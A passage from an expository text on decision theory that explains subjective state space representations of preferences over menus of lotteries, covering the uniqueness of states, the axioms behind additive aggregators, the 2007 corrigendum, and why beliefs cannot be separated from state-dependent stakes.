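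If the agent prefers x′ to x, we can enlarge x within x′ as far as possible without making it better than the original x, and the enlargement must stop before it reaches x′. We then add one more lottery from x′, just outside a smooth part of the enlarged menu's boundary. If the lottery is close enough to the boundary, adding it changes the support function only in a tiny arc around a single direction. That direction can't be one of those kept, because x′ offers no extra utility there, so the addition doesn't improve the menu. The enlargement could therefore have continued, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the agent prefers x.

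We can therefore infer little about how the agent thinks from the existence of a representation alone. For example, an agent that values each menu by the area of the smallest convex shape containing its lotteries meets all four conditions. It has a representation in which every direction on the circle is a relevant state, although it may care only about area and expect no change in its tastes.

### Why two different sets of states cannot both fit

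Suppose that two representations, P and Q, fit the same agent, both with finitely many states, and that Q has a state t that P lacks. We draw a small disc in the middle of the triangle. For every state in P or Q, we draw the indifference line that just touches the disc on the side the state's arrow points to, and we discard the lotteries beyond that line. The remaining lotteries form a polygon, x. Every state's line forms an edge of x, because the lines for different arrows touch the disc at different points.

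Removing the line for state t creates a new menu x′, which consists of x and the lotteries that only this line had excluded, a small region beyond one edge. In every other state, the best utility is unchanged, because that state's line still sets the limit and x already reached it. In state t, the best utility is higher.

P has no state t, so it gives x and x′ the same value, and the agent must be indifferent between them. But if the aggregator in Q is strictly increasing, meaning that a gain in any state improves the menu, the agent must strictly prefer x′, which contradicts that indifference. The lottery test for the longer-menus agent used the same kind of comparison, with an addition that helped in one state of B and in no state of A.

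A weak representation doesn't need a strictly increasing aggregator, so a difference in t might not affect Q's ranking in this comparison. For example, an agent that judges menus by their worst state ignores improvements in all the others. Because t is relevant, there are two menus, y and z, that offer the same best utility in each of Q's other states but that the agent doesn't rank as equal. This doesn't immediately contradict P, because y and z may also differ in states that only P contains.

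One way to finish the proof is to turn y into z in many small steps. Begin by mixing both menus with a small disc, which rounds off their corners. Once the corners are round, we can raise or lower the best utility in one state slightly, by adding a lottery or shaving off an edge, without affecting any other state in P or Q. Divide each step into two parts:

1. Change the best utility in t. No state in P has changed, so the agent is indifferent.
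2. Make the changes in the states that belong to P but not to Q. No state in Q has changed, so the agent is again indifferent.

The states that belong to both P and Q don't need to change, because y and z agree on them. The agent is therefore indifferent at every step, so it is indifferent between the rounded versions of y and z. Since the disc can be as small as we like, by continuity the agent is also indifferent between y and z themselves. This contradicts the fact that it does not rank them as equal, so Q can't have a state that P lacks. By the same argument, P can't have a state that Q lacks.

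With infinitely many states, we can no longer adjust one state while leaving its neighbours alone. Suppose an agent's later preference could be any direction in some arc of the circle. We could drop most of those directions and keep a countable set that comes arbitrarily close to each of them. The best utility in a dropped direction is the limit of the best utilities in nearby ones, so an aggregator can reconstruct it. An observer can therefore identify the arc, but can't tell whether a particular direction inside it is a state. This matters little in practice. *Revealed Preference and the Subjective State Space Hypothesis* (Payró, 2019) shows that, for additive representations, an observer who sees finitely many choices can't even distinguish a finite set of states from an infinite one.

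Uniqueness also makes it possible to compare agents, which was a problem when the same choices were compatible with either three states or six. Dekel and colleagues call one agent more uncertain than another if every addition to a menu that matters to the second agent also matters to the first. They prove that the first agent then has all of the second's states, and possibly others. If two agents have three states each but none in common, neither is more uncertain than the other.

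The aggregator is also unique, apart from changes that don't affect the ranking. We can relabel the states, or double the utilities in one state and have the aggregator halve them again. But Ahn and Sarver (2013) note in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* that neither the agent's beliefs about the states nor the sizes of its utilities are unique in this model.

### Finding the states by shaving a disc

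The proof suggests a way to find an agent's states, at least if the agent's aggregator is strictly increasing. We can offer the agent a disc of lotteries around the centre of the triangle. The supplement by Dekel and colleagues shows that, with K prizes, any ball around the centre with a radius below 1/K fits among the possible lotteries, so a radius of 0.3 is safe for three prizes. Each later preference has a single best lottery on the disc, which is the point on the edge that its arrow points to.

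If we cut a thin cap off the disc in some direction, an agent with a state in that direction loses its best lottery for that state, so it strictly prefers the whole disc. If no state has its best lottery inside the cap, the cut leaves the best utility in each state unchanged, so the agent is indifferent between the two menus.

Thinner caps make the test more precise. A cap whose depth is a fraction d of the radius removes the best lottery for exactly the directions within an angle θ of its centre, where cos θ = 1 − d. When d is 1%, θ is about 8 degrees, so it takes 23 caps to cover the circle. The observer can then search the arcs that matter with thinner caps. If A is right, the longer-menus agent would object to losing caps around the directions of the three corners. If B or C is right, it would object to losing caps 30 degrees to one side or the other.

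A real observer can't easily offer a disc, but 36 lotteries spaced evenly around its edge will do. For each direction, the best of these is the nearest one. Removing a lottery therefore makes an agent worse off only if one of the agent's states is within 5 degrees of that lottery. This test misses a state exactly halfway between two neighboring lotteries, because the agent can choose the one that remains and be just as well off. Rotating the 36 lotteries slightly and repeating the test solves this.

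Two practical problems remain. The first is that greater precision relies on smaller differences in utility. Halving the angle makes the cap about four times thinner and reduces the most utility the agent can lose in any state by the same factor, so an agent that makes small mistakes, or doesn't notice small differences, will soon appear indifferent to everything. The second is that the number of tests grows quickly with the number of prizes. With four prizes, the disc becomes a ball and the directions cover a sphere. Covering them all then takes at least 200 caps of 8 degrees, and with five prizes it takes more than 1,600.

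### What the expected-utility restriction does

Each cap reveals the slope of an indifference line at one place in the triangle. Under expected utility, a later preference's indifference lines are all parallel, so this one slope is enough to identify the preference. Without expected utility, how the agent ranks lotteries near the edge of the disc would be little evidence of how it ranks them elsewhere.

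Without the restriction to expected utility, we can easily construct a rival set of states. For an agent with a single later preference, with expected utility U, we choose a standard c and replace the one state with two. In the low state, utility is U up to c and stays at c for anything better. In the high state, utility is c for anything up to c and U above it. If the best lottery on a menu has utility m, the best utilities in the two states add up to m + c, so the new representation ranks every menu as the old one did. But it describes an agent that is unsure whether it will want a merely decent meal or care only about an excellent one, whereas the original agent knew what it would want. Neither new preference satisfies expected utility, because each is indifferent among all the lotteries in one region of the triangle but not among the rest.

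This rival needs two states where one was enough, and Dekel and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose an agent has a representation with finitely many expected-utility states and a strictly increasing aggregator. Then any other representation with a strictly increasing aggregator has either the same states or a larger number of states, even if its states don't satisfy expected utility.

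To see why, take one of the agent's states and a lottery β inside the triangle, and let H be the menu of all lotteries no better than β in that state. Adding any other lottery to H improves the menu. A rival representation can reproduce this only if H is the intersection of sets that each contain every lottery up to some utility level in one of the rival's states. Indifference to randomisation makes these sets convex, and a finite number of convex sets can intersect in a region with one straight cut across the triangle only if one of them is that region. So H must be one of these sets for some rival state. The agent's other states give differently sloped cuts through β, and one rival state can't produce two of them because its sets are nested. The rival therefore needs at least one state for each of the agent's.

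Simplicity is a good reason to prefer the expected-utility states, but it doesn't show that they are the agent's real later preferences. Dekel and colleagues point out that a single later preference that violates expected utility can produce a ranking of menus that takes several expected-utility states to represent. Their uniqueness theorem rules out only other sets of expected-utility states.

Recent work on choices *from* menus shows how much uniqueness depends on the restriction to expected utility. The observer records how often an agent picks each lottery from a menu and tries to recover the probabilities of the agent's possible preferences. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that these probabilities can be recovered if all the preferences satisfy expected utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof for money prizes.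 Choices between one lottery and others close to it reveal how often each slope of the indifference lines occurs at that point. Each preference's indifference lines are parallel under expected utility, so each slope determines a complete preference.

Lin then allows indifference lines that are straight but not parallel. The observer can still learn how often each slope occurs at every lottery, but not which slopes at different lotteries belong to the same preference. In Lin's counterexample, an agent has two equally likely preferences that share one indifference line and agree about which side of it is better. Swapping the parts of the two preferences that lie below that line gives two new preferences that produce the same choice frequencies as the original pair.

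The same swap can mislead an observer of menu choices. Suppose the agent adds up the best utilities in the two states, and both states give the shared line the same utility. If a menu has a lottery above the line, only the upper parts of the preferences affect its value. If it has none, only the lower parts do, and their sum is the same whichever state each part belongs to. The swap therefore changes the later preferences without changing the value of any menu. Expected-utility preferences can't be combined in this way, because two of them that share a line and agree on which side of it is better are the same preference.

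Uniqueness doesn't require parallel indifference lines, at least for choices from menus. Lin proves that it still holds under disappointment aversion, a model that adds one number to let the agent treat outcomes above a lottery's overall value differently from those below it. Under weighted expected utility, where the prizes also carry weights and the indifference lines all meet at a point outside the triangle, uniqueness holds with three prizes but fails with four or more. Both models are small departures from expected utility, so an observer can't assume that the states are nearly unique just because the agent nearly satisfies expected utility. Lin leaves open what feature of a model guarantees uniqueness.

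## How the states are weighed, and which axioms this needs

Two diners with the same two possible tastes can still rank menus differently if they have different aggregators, the rules for combining the best utility a menu offers in each state. One diner may add the two utilities, while the other considers only the lower one. When menus contain lotteries, an observer can identify the aggregator almost as well as the states.

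Dekel and colleagues call the aggregator "essentially unique". An observer can relabel the states, rescale their utilities, or replace the value of every menu with an increasing function of it, and still describe the same choices. Adding utilities and multiplying their exponentials therefore count as the same rule. The aggregator also has meaning only for combinations of utilities that some menu can deliver. If two states rank all lotteries in exactly opposite ways, no menu can be bad in both, so the aggregator has no meaning for that combination.

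### A product that passes for a sum

With menus of certain options, we can't even tell whether an agent adds. Dekel and colleagues show this with three options and three states, where each option is the favourite in one state. Give an option utility 2 in its own state and 1 in the other two. These are the later preferences of representation A, which described the longer-menus agent. But suppose this agent multiplies the best utilities in the first two states and adds the third:

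V(x) = a₁ × a₂ + a₃.

No weighted sum over these three states ranks menus as the agent does. The three single options tie, so the weights would have to be equal, and then the three pairs would tie too. But the agent prefers {b1, b2} to the other pairs.

A sum over different states does work. Let the utilities of b1, b2 and b3 be (3, 0, 1) in one state, (0, 3, 1) in another and (4, 4, 5) in a third.

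| Menu | Product rule | Sum over the new states |
|---|---|---|
| Any single option | 3 | 7 |
| {b1, b3} or {b2, b3} | 4 | 9 |
| {b1, b2} | 5 | 10 |
| All three | 6 | 11 |

The two columns put the menus in the same order. Dekel and colleagues report that, in Kreps's setting, the observer can't rule out the second column by restricting which later preferences are allowed, because any restriction that leaves an additive representation for every agent Kreps considered also allows some fundamentally non-additive rule.

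A menu containing only an even chance of b1 or b2 is enough to distinguish the two columns. Under the product rule, the lottery's utilities in the three states are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so it is worth 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25, more than either option for certain. Under the sum it is worth 7, the same as each option. A sum of expected utilities always values a single lottery at the average value of its prizes, so an agent that prefers this lottery to both b1 and b2 is not using a sum. Choosing other states can't make a sum fit this preference, because the states are now unique.

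### Independence for menus

The assumption that turns the aggregator into a sum concerns mixtures of menus. Mixing x and z in the proportions λ and 1 − λ gives the menu

λx + (1 − λ)z = all lotteries λβ + (1 − λ)γ, with β from x and γ from z.

Independence requires that if the agent prefers x to y, it also prefers λx + (1 − λ)z to λy + (1 − λ)z, for every menu z and every λ with 0 < λ ≤ 1.

Independence implies indifference to randomisation and is much stronger. Mixing the menu {b1, b2} half and half with the line segment between b1 and b2 gives the segment back, because the mixtures with b1 fill the half nearer b1 and the mixtures with b2 fill the rest. Mixing the segment with itself also gives the segment. So the agent must be indifferent between the menu and the segment, because if it preferred either one, independence would make it prefer the segment to itself. The supplement by Dekel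 and colleagues extends this argument to every menu, without using continuity.

Dekel and colleagues argue in two steps that a rational agent should satisfy independence. The first step is the usual argument for independence, with menus as the prizes. Suppose a coin toss decides which menu the agent gets. One gamble gives x on heads, the other gives y on heads, and both give z on tails. Since the gambles differ only on heads, the agent should prefer the one with x exactly when it prefers x to y.

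The second step replaces the gamble with the mixture. Let x be {steak, chicken} and z be {fish}. In the gamble, the coin lands first, and on heads the diner orders from x. In the mixture, the diner orders first, choosing between "steak on heads, fish on tails" and "chicken on heads, fish on tails", and then the coin lands. A diner whose later preferences follow expected utility will choose the first option if and only if they would have ordered steak from x. Both arrangements then give the same chance of each dish, so the diner should be indifferent between them. Nehring's bets on menus rely on something like the first step but not on the second.

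The cautious agent, which judges a menu by its worst state, fails at the first step. Suppose steak is worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and chicken is the reverse. Then {steak} and {chicken} are both worth 0, but an even chance of either is worth 0.5 in both states, so the agent strictly prefers it. The timing of the coin toss hardly matters here, because each menu has only one option and there is no choice to make from it. The agent values the toss as a hedge. This preference isn't obviously a mistake. Daniel Ellsberg's work in the 1960s led many to accept a similar aversion to unknown probabilities as reasonable, and Dekel and colleagues leave open whether unforeseen contingencies give sensible people a comparable reason to violate their axioms.

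The second step fails for people who behave as in Allais's paradox. Such a person might take $2,400 for certain over a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If they have a 34% chance of getting to choose from the first pair, and get nothing otherwise, their choice depends on when they make it, so they have no reason to be indifferent to the timing. If they choose after learning that they have won, they take the sure money, which amounts to a 34% chance of $2,400 overall. If they have to choose beforehand, they take the gamble, which amounts to a 33% chance of $2,500 overall.

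Even someone with expected-utility preferences may care about when uncertainty is resolved. A diner who has to buy the wine by noon would rather have the coin land in the morning. Dekel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't care about this timing, and they present their whole argument as being about what a rational agent should do, not as a prediction about people.

### From independence to a weighted sum

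If an agent's ranking satisfies weak order, continuity and independence, some function V represents it and respects mixing:

V(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λV(x) + (1 − λ)V(y).

A function with this property is called affine. The proof applies the standard theorem behind expected utility to closed, convex menus in place of lotteries. It uses only these menus because mixing other menus in two stages can give a different menu from mixing them once. V is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so ratios of differences in value don't depend on which V is chosen.

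With finitely many states, the rest is easy. The value of a menu depends only on its best utility in each state, and mixing menus averages those utilities. A function of a few numbers that respects averages has to be a weighted sum plus a constant. If we use arrows of length one for the states, as before, and set the value of the centre of the triangle to zero, then

V(x) = Σ w(s) σ(s), with the sum over all states s,

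where σ(s) is the menu's best utility in direction s.

With infinitely many directions, we need the Riesz representation theorem, by which any continuous linear rule that assigns a number to every continuous function on the circle is an integral with respect to some distribution of weight around the circle. V assigns numbers only to support functions, so Dekel and colleagues first extend it to multiples of differences between support functions, assigning each one the same multiple of the difference between the two menus' values. These functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, so if V changes little when the function changes little, it extends to all continuous functions. The Riesz theorem then gives the weights, and the states are the directions where the weight lies.

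For example, an agent that values menus by the perimeter of their convex shape weights all directions equally, because the perimeter is the integral of the support function around the circle. An agent that values menus by area has the same states but violates independence, because an equal mixture of a disc and a long, thin shape of the same area has a larger area than either.

*Lexicographic Expected Utility with a Subjective State Space* (Higashi and Hyogo, 2008) discusses a further axiom that rules out infinitely many states. It requires every menu to have a finite critical subset. A critical subset is a set of lotteries from the menu's convex hull (all mixtures of the menu's lotteries) such that any menu that contains this set and lies within the hull is as good as the original. For an agent described by A, a disc has a critical subset of three lotteries, the best one for each state.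 For the perimeter agent, the disc has no finite critical subset, because any polygon inside it has a shorter perimeter. Together with weak order, continuity, nontriviality and independence, this axiom guarantees that a weighted sum over finitely many states represents the agent's preferences.

Continuity also rules out some preferences. Higashi and Hyogo imagine someone who used to love peanut butter and is now allergic to it. This person prefers a menu of an ordinary orange and peanut butter to the ordinary orange alone, in case the allergy disappears. But if another orange is even slightly more likely to be sweet, they prefer that orange alone to the menu. As the difference between the oranges shrinks to zero, continuity would require the ordinary orange alone to be at least as good as the menu, so these preferences violate it.

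The state without the allergy matters to this person, but any positive weight on it would be too large. Higashi and Hyogo weaken continuity and get a hierarchy of weights, in which the second level only breaks ties in the first. No gain in a second-level state can then make up for a loss in a first-level state.

### The gap in the 2001 proof

The original proof went wrong in the extension to differences of support functions. Christopher Chambers first noticed that it assumed V changes little when such a difference is small, which doesn't follow from continuity on menus. In 2007 Dekel and colleagues published a corrigendum with a counterexample and a new axiom.

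In the counterexample, we pick a direction s* and an infinite sequence of directions s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, with sₙ at a distance of 1/n² from s*. The agent values menus by

V(x) = Σ [σ(sₙ) − σ(s*)], with the sum over all n.

A menu's best utilities in two directions differ by no more than the distance between the directions, so the terms shrink at least as fast as 1/n² and the sum is finite. V satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality and independence. But it puts a weight of 1 on each of infinitely many directions and would need an infinite negative weight on s* to balance them, which no additive representation allows.

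A small change to one menu shows the problem. The menu contains all the lotteries that are no better than the centre of the triangle in direction s*, and we add one lottery a distance ε beyond that limit. This raises the best utility in direction s* by ε, and every term of the sum subtracts that utility. The new lottery doesn't raise the best utility in the first several directions of the sequence, so each of those terms falls by the full ε. When ε is one millionth, there are 20 such directions, and the menu's value falls by at least 20ε. When ε is one ten-billionth, there are 202. As ε shrinks, the total loss still goes to zero, as continuity requires, but the loss per unit of distance grows without limit.

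The new axiom, L continuity, puts a ceiling on that ratio. It requires two fixed menus, which we can think of as the best and the worst, and a number N. Whenever two menus x and y are within ε of each other (with ε below 1/N), the agent must satisfy

(1 − Nε)x + Nε(best) is at least as good as (1 − Nε)y + Nε(worst).

However much the agent prefers y to x, mixing a share Nε of the best menu into x and the same share of the worst menu into y cancels the preference. The L in L continuity stands for Lipschitz, which describes a function whose value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. Dekel and colleagues prove that an agent has an additive representation if and only if it satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality, independence and L continuity. Neither continuity nor L continuity implies the other, even given independence.

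Many applications don't need the new axiom. With finitely many states, the total weight is finite, and it limits how fast V can change. Monotonicity is also enough, because it makes all the weights positive. A disc of radius r around the centre offers a best utility of r in every direction, so its value is r times the total weight. Since that value is finite, the total weight must be too. In the counterexample, the disc's best utilities cancel term by term, so its value is exactly zero however large the weights are.

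The supplement has a more direct proof for the monotonic case. Suppose there are three prizes and the menus x and y are within 0.01 of each other. Mixing 3% of the centre into y shrinks it slightly, and mixing 3% of the menu of all lotteries into x enlarges it slightly. The enlarged x contains the shrunken y, so a monotonic agent finds the enlarged x at least as good as the shrunken y.

L continuity is still used where neither shortcut applies. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, the agent values being able to use private information to choose well but dislikes having turned down options that look better in hindsight. The model allows infinitely many states and both positive and negative weights, so it assumes L continuity.

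### Weighing without adding

An agent can care about every state without adding up utilities. Dekel and colleagues call a representation ordinal when its aggregator is strictly increasing. The agent with the rule a₁ × a₂ + a₃ has an ordinal representation, because the rule is strictly increasing when utilities are always at least 1, as this agent's are.

To obtain such representations, the 2001 paper assumed monotonicity and a weaker form of independence that applies only when one menu contains the other. If adding lotteries to a menu makes it strictly better, the larger menu must remain strictly better after both are mixed with any third menu. The idea of the proof is to take one comparison in which a state matters and extend it to other menus by mixing, until the state matters everywhere.

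Jacob Sagi found an agent for which this fails. There are three prizes and two states:

| Prize | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 2 |

The agent multiplies the best utility in the first state by the best utility in the second. It values {a} at 0 × 0 = 0 and {a, b} at 0 × 1 = 0, so it is indifferent between them, even though adding b raises the best utility in the second state from 0 to 1. No strictly increasing aggregator over these states can reproduce this indifference, and because the states are unique, there are no other states to use instead.

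Yet the agent satisfies the original axiom. If a larger menu is strictly better than a smaller one inside it, both of the larger menu's factors must be positive. They stay positive after mixing, so the larger menu still has the higher product. The original axiom doesn't cover indifference, which mixing can end. The agent here is indifferent between the two menus until both are mixed half and half with {c}. The first becomes a single lottery worth 1 in each state, for a product of 1. The second also contains an even chance of b or c, worth 1 in the first state and 1.5 in the second, so its product is 1.5 and the agent prefers it.

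A footnote in the 2001 paper claimed that the strict version of the axiom implies the version for indifference. The corrigendum assumes both versions. Under the indifference version, if adding lotteries to a menu makes no difference, it must still make no difference after mixing. With this change, the theorem holds as originally stated. Neither of the two main corrections affects the uniqueness of the states.

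The corrected axiom also matters for counting states. The earlier result that an expected-utility representation uses the fewest possible states requires a strictly increasing aggregator. An expected-utility representation with such an aggregator exists if and only if the agent satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality, monotonicity and the corrected weak independence. If this representation needs infinitely many states, so does every other representation of the agent's preferences.

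Without weak independence, representing an agent with expected-utility states can make it look more uncertain than it is. Suppose a diner knows they will want to avoid surprises. They rank lotteries between steak and fish by the larger of the two probabilities, so either dish for certain is worth 1 and an even chance of each is worth 0.5. This is a single later preference, but it violates expected utility. Representing the diner's ranking of menus with expected-utility states takes two states, one in which they want steak and one in which they want fish, and an aggregator that takes the larger of the two best utilities.

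That aggregator isn't strictly increasing, and the diner's choices reveal this. The diner is indifferent between {steak} and {steak, fish}. Mixing each menu half and half with {fish} breaks the indifference, because the first then offers only an even chance of steak or fish, worth 0.5, while the second also offers fish for certain, worth 1. An observer who runs this test will know not to take the two states as evidence of two possible tastes.

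### Reading off the weights

If the agent satisfies independence and has finitely many states, the observer can measure the states' relative weights with the same disc and caps used to locate them. Suppose the observer cuts a cap of depth h from the disc, centred on the direction of state s and thin enough not to change the best utility in any other state. The best utility in s falls by exactly h, so the menu's value falls by w(s) × h. An equal cap centred on the direction of another state t lowers the value by w(t) × h. The ratio of the two losses is the ratio of the weights, w(s)/w(t).

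The diner who probably wants steak had weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing each evening's utilities by about 4.55 gives an arrow of length one, and multiplying the weights by the same number to compensate gives about 4.09 and 0.45. Cutting a cap of depth 0.003 from a disc of radius 0.3 lowers the disc's value to the diner by about 0.0123 if the cap is in the steak direction and 0.0014 if it is in the chicken direction, a ratio of nine to one.

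The observer sees only rankings, not these losses, but can find their ratio by using mixtures. The observer mixes the disc that lacks the steak cap with the whole disc, and adjusts the proportions until the diner is indifferent between the mixture and the disc that lacks the chicken cap. This happens when the disc without the steak cap makes up one ninth of the mixture, because a ninth of the larger loss equals the smaller one. This share is the ratio of the weights, which need not be a ratio of probabilities.

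The cap has to be centred closely on the state. If its centre is off by half the cap's angle, the loss is only about a quarter of what it should be, and the observer will underestimate the weight. The observer should therefore locate each state with much thinner caps before weighing it.

The observer can also repeat the measurement on a menu of a different shape to check whether the ratio stays the same, as it does with a weighted sum. If the agent instead multiplies the best utilities in two states, a small loss in one lowers the menu's value by that loss times the best utility in the other, so the ratio changes with the menu. A changing ratio shows that independence fails and that the agent has no fixed weights to measure.

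| Axiom | What it secures, alongside the others | An agent that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | One ranking of all menus for V to follow | One that can't compare some menus |
| Continuity | An exchange rate between states | The peanut-butter lover with an allergy |
| Nontriviality | At least one state | One that is indifferent to everything |
| Indifference to randomisation | A representation with expected-utility states | The diner who wants a coin to decide |
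| Monotonicity | No negative weights | The dieter |
| Weak independence, as corrected | With monotonicity, a strictly increasing aggregator and the fewest states | Sagi's agent |
| Independence | A weighted sum | The cautious agent |
| L continuity | A finite total weight when there are infinitely many states and weights of both signs | The agent in the 2007 counterexample |
| A finite critical subset for every menu | Finitely many states | The perimeter agent |

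## Why probability and intensity cannot be told apart

The diner's weights are in a ratio of nine to one. This could be because the diner thinks an evening of wanting steak is nine times as likely as an evening of wanting chicken. It could also be that the two are equally likely, and getting the right dish matters nine times as much when the diner wants steak. An observer can't tell which is true from any ranking of menus, even a complete ranking by an agent who satisfies every axiom.

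### Which representations are equivalent

Take the weighted sum over finitely many states again, now with weights p(s) that add up to one:

V(x) = Σ p(s) · max u(b, s).

The weights are all positive, so they look like probabilities. As before, every state is relevant and no two states share a preference.

Ahn and Sarver state exactly which other representations of this form fit the same agent. Probabilities q and utilities v give the same ranking of menus if and only if, after any relabelling of the states,

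v(b, s) = α(s) · u(b, s) + β(s) and q(s) = c · p(s) / α(s).

Each state has its own positive factor α(s) and constant β(s). The number c is the same for every state and makes the new probabilities add up to one. So we can multiply a state's utilities by any positive number if we divide its probability by the same number and then rescale all the probabilities together.

It is easy to prove that these changes leave the ranking alone. Because α(s) is positive, whichever lottery is best under u is also best under v, and its utility is α(s) times the old best utility, plus β(s). Multiplying by q(s) cancels the factor α(s). Adding up the states gives

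Σ q(s) · max v(b, s) = c · V(x) + Σ q(s) β(s).

The last term is the same for every menu, and c is positive, so the new formula ranks menus exactly as the old one did.

The converse holds because the states and the ratios of their weights are unique once every arrow is rescaled to length one. Each state's weight is then its probability times its arrow's original length, so if two representations of the same choices have different probabilities, their arrow lengths must also differ in a way that keeps these ratios the same.

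I call the size of the utility differences in a state its stakes. In the first of two accounts of the diner, the stakes are 1 on both evenings.

| | First account: wants steak | First account: wants chicken | Second account: wants steak | Second account: wants chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stakes | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of steak | 10 | 2 | 18 | 0.4 |
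| Utility of chicken | 4 | 8 | 7.2 | 1.6 |

In the first account, {steak} is worth 9.2 and {steak, chicken} is worth 9.8. In the second, {steak} is worth 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 9.2, and {steak, chicken} is worth 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 9.8. Every other menu also has the same value in both accounts. Because the values match, and not just their order, bets with menus as prizes can't separate the accounts either.

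Here c is 1, because 0.9/1.8 and 0.1/0.2 add up to 1. If we instead triple the utilities on the steak evening and leave the others unchanged, the division gives 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4, so c must be 2.5. The probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and every menu is worth 2.5 times as much as before.

The observer can identify the product of each state's probability and its stakes, up to one common scale, but neither factor separately. Any positive probabilities will fit the choices if the stakes are adjusted to keep the products the same. The steak evening could have a probability of one in a million and stakes of 900,000. The observer can rule out a probability of zero, but can't tell which evening is more likely.

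The difference matters to a cook who wants to know how much chicken to buy. Offered both dishes, the diner orders steak on nine evenings out of ten in the first account and on half of them in the second. (A record of those orders would separate the accounts, which is Ahn and Sarver's own remedy.)

An observer could get unique weights by convention, setting the best dish to 1 and the worst to 0 in every state, but the weights would depend on the list of dishes. With steak, chicken and fish on the list, the diner's utilities span 6 points on each evening, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose we add lobster, worth 16 on the steak evening and 8 on the chicken evening. The utilities now span 12 points on the steak evening and still span 6 on the chicken evening, so the weights become 18/19 and 1/19. The apparent probability of wanting chicken falls from 10% to about 5%, although the diner's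 tastes are the same as before.

### The same problem with ordinary bets

Economists knew of this problem long before it came up with menus. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, and may or may not recover within the year. For $10,000 she can buy insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. The problem is to infer from this how likely she thinks he is to recover.

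If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives him a 90% chance, because a 90% chance of losing $10,000 balances a 10% chance of gaining $90,000. But she may value money more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies that she gives him only a 10% chance.

Paying her for an accurate forecast doesn't reveal her probability, because the forecast is itself a bet. A quadratic scoring rule, a standard way to elicit probabilities, deducts more money the further her forecast is from what happens. She therefore shifts her forecast towards the outcome in which she values money more. If she believes the chance of recovery is 10%, and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her after a recovery, her best report is 90%.

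Savage's theory and the version that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963 both give unique probabilities because they use one utility function for all states of the world. In a letter to Aumann, Savage called this assumption a serious problem but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Tsakas separates two assumptions that economists often confuse. The first is that the agent ranks outcomes, including risky ones, the same way in every state. Ordinary choices can test this. For example, if a woman likes gambling only when her husband is healthy, no single utility function will fit both states. The second assumption is that the utilities themselves are the same in every state, so that a dollar is worth as much in one as in another. Choices among bets can't test this, because a representation with different utilities and different probabilities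 fits them equally well. The observer therefore has to choose whether to make the second assumption, even when the first holds.

An observer of menu choices can't assume that the agent's whole utility function is the same in every subjective state, because an agent values flexibility only if its tastes vary. To identify probabilities, the observer therefore has to find something else that stays fixed across states.

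### Money and tomorrow's dinner

Dekel and colleagues conjectured in 2001 that probabilities would be unique if the utility in each state were the sum of two terms, one of which was the same in every state. The utility of money is an obvious candidate for that shared term. Schenone (2016), in *Identifying subjective beliefs in subjective state space models*, proved the conjecture without adding observable states or other objective elements to the model.

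The observer can use a rebate to find the probability that the diner wants chicken. Suppose an extra dollar adds 1 to the diner's utility on either evening, and the observer adds a one-dollar rebate on chicken to the menu {steak, chicken}. When the diner wants steak, the rebate is useless, because chicken with a dollar is worth 5 and steak is worth 10. When the diner wants chicken, the rebate adds 1. If the diner wants chicken 10% of the time, the rebate is therefore exactly as good as a 10% chance of a dollar with either dish. The observer can vary the chance of a dollar until the diner is indifferent between it and the rebate, and that chance equals the probability of wanting chicken.

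The second account can still fit these choices if a dollar is worth 1.8 when the diner wants steak and 0.2 when the diner wants chicken. The rebate is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A 10% chance of a dollar with either dish is also worth 0.1, because a dollar is worth 1 on average. We reject this account only because we assumed that money has the same value on both evenings.

We can test parts of the assumption. If the two terms are additive, an even chance of steak with a dollar or chicken without one should be as good as an even chance of steak without a dollar or chicken with one. And if the diner ranks gambles over money the same way on both evenings, then once the dish is fixed, being able to wait until the evening to choose between two such gambles should have no value. But both tests would give the same results under the second account, so they can't show that a dollar is worth the same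 on both evenings.

The future can do the same job as money. Sadowski and Krishna (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, study an agent that faces an endless series of choices, as people do when they decide how much to spend and how much to save. Each choice determines both what the agent consumes now and what it can choose from later. In the simplest case, tonight's taste gives no information about tomorrow's, and a menu x of pairs (b, y), each a dish tonight and a menu for tomorrow, has the value

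V(x) = Σ p(s) · max [u(b, s) + δV(y)].

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about tomorrow. The term δV(y) doesn't depend on tonight's taste, so a better menu tomorrow can replace the dollar in the rebate. In the full model, the distribution of tastes can depend on an observable state that changes over time. Sadowski and Krishna prove that the agent's beliefs and discount factor are unique. A special case of their result covers ordinary bets when utility varies with the observable state, as in the wife's problem. In *Subjective Dynamic Information Constraints* (2016), Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski obtain unique beliefs and a common scale of utility even for an agent that also chooses what to learn in each period.

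This remedy also relies on an untestable assumption, that the agent is equally patient whatever its taste. Suppose someone thinks the two tastes are equally likely, but has a discount factor of 0.9 when wanting steak and 0.3 when wanting chicken. The two states contribute 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the total weight on tomorrow, which is 0.6. This person therefore makes the same choices as someone with a constant discount factor of 0.6, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and suitably rescaled utilities for tonight's dishes. An observer who assumes constant patience will infer probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.5 each, and won't be able to detect the error from the data.

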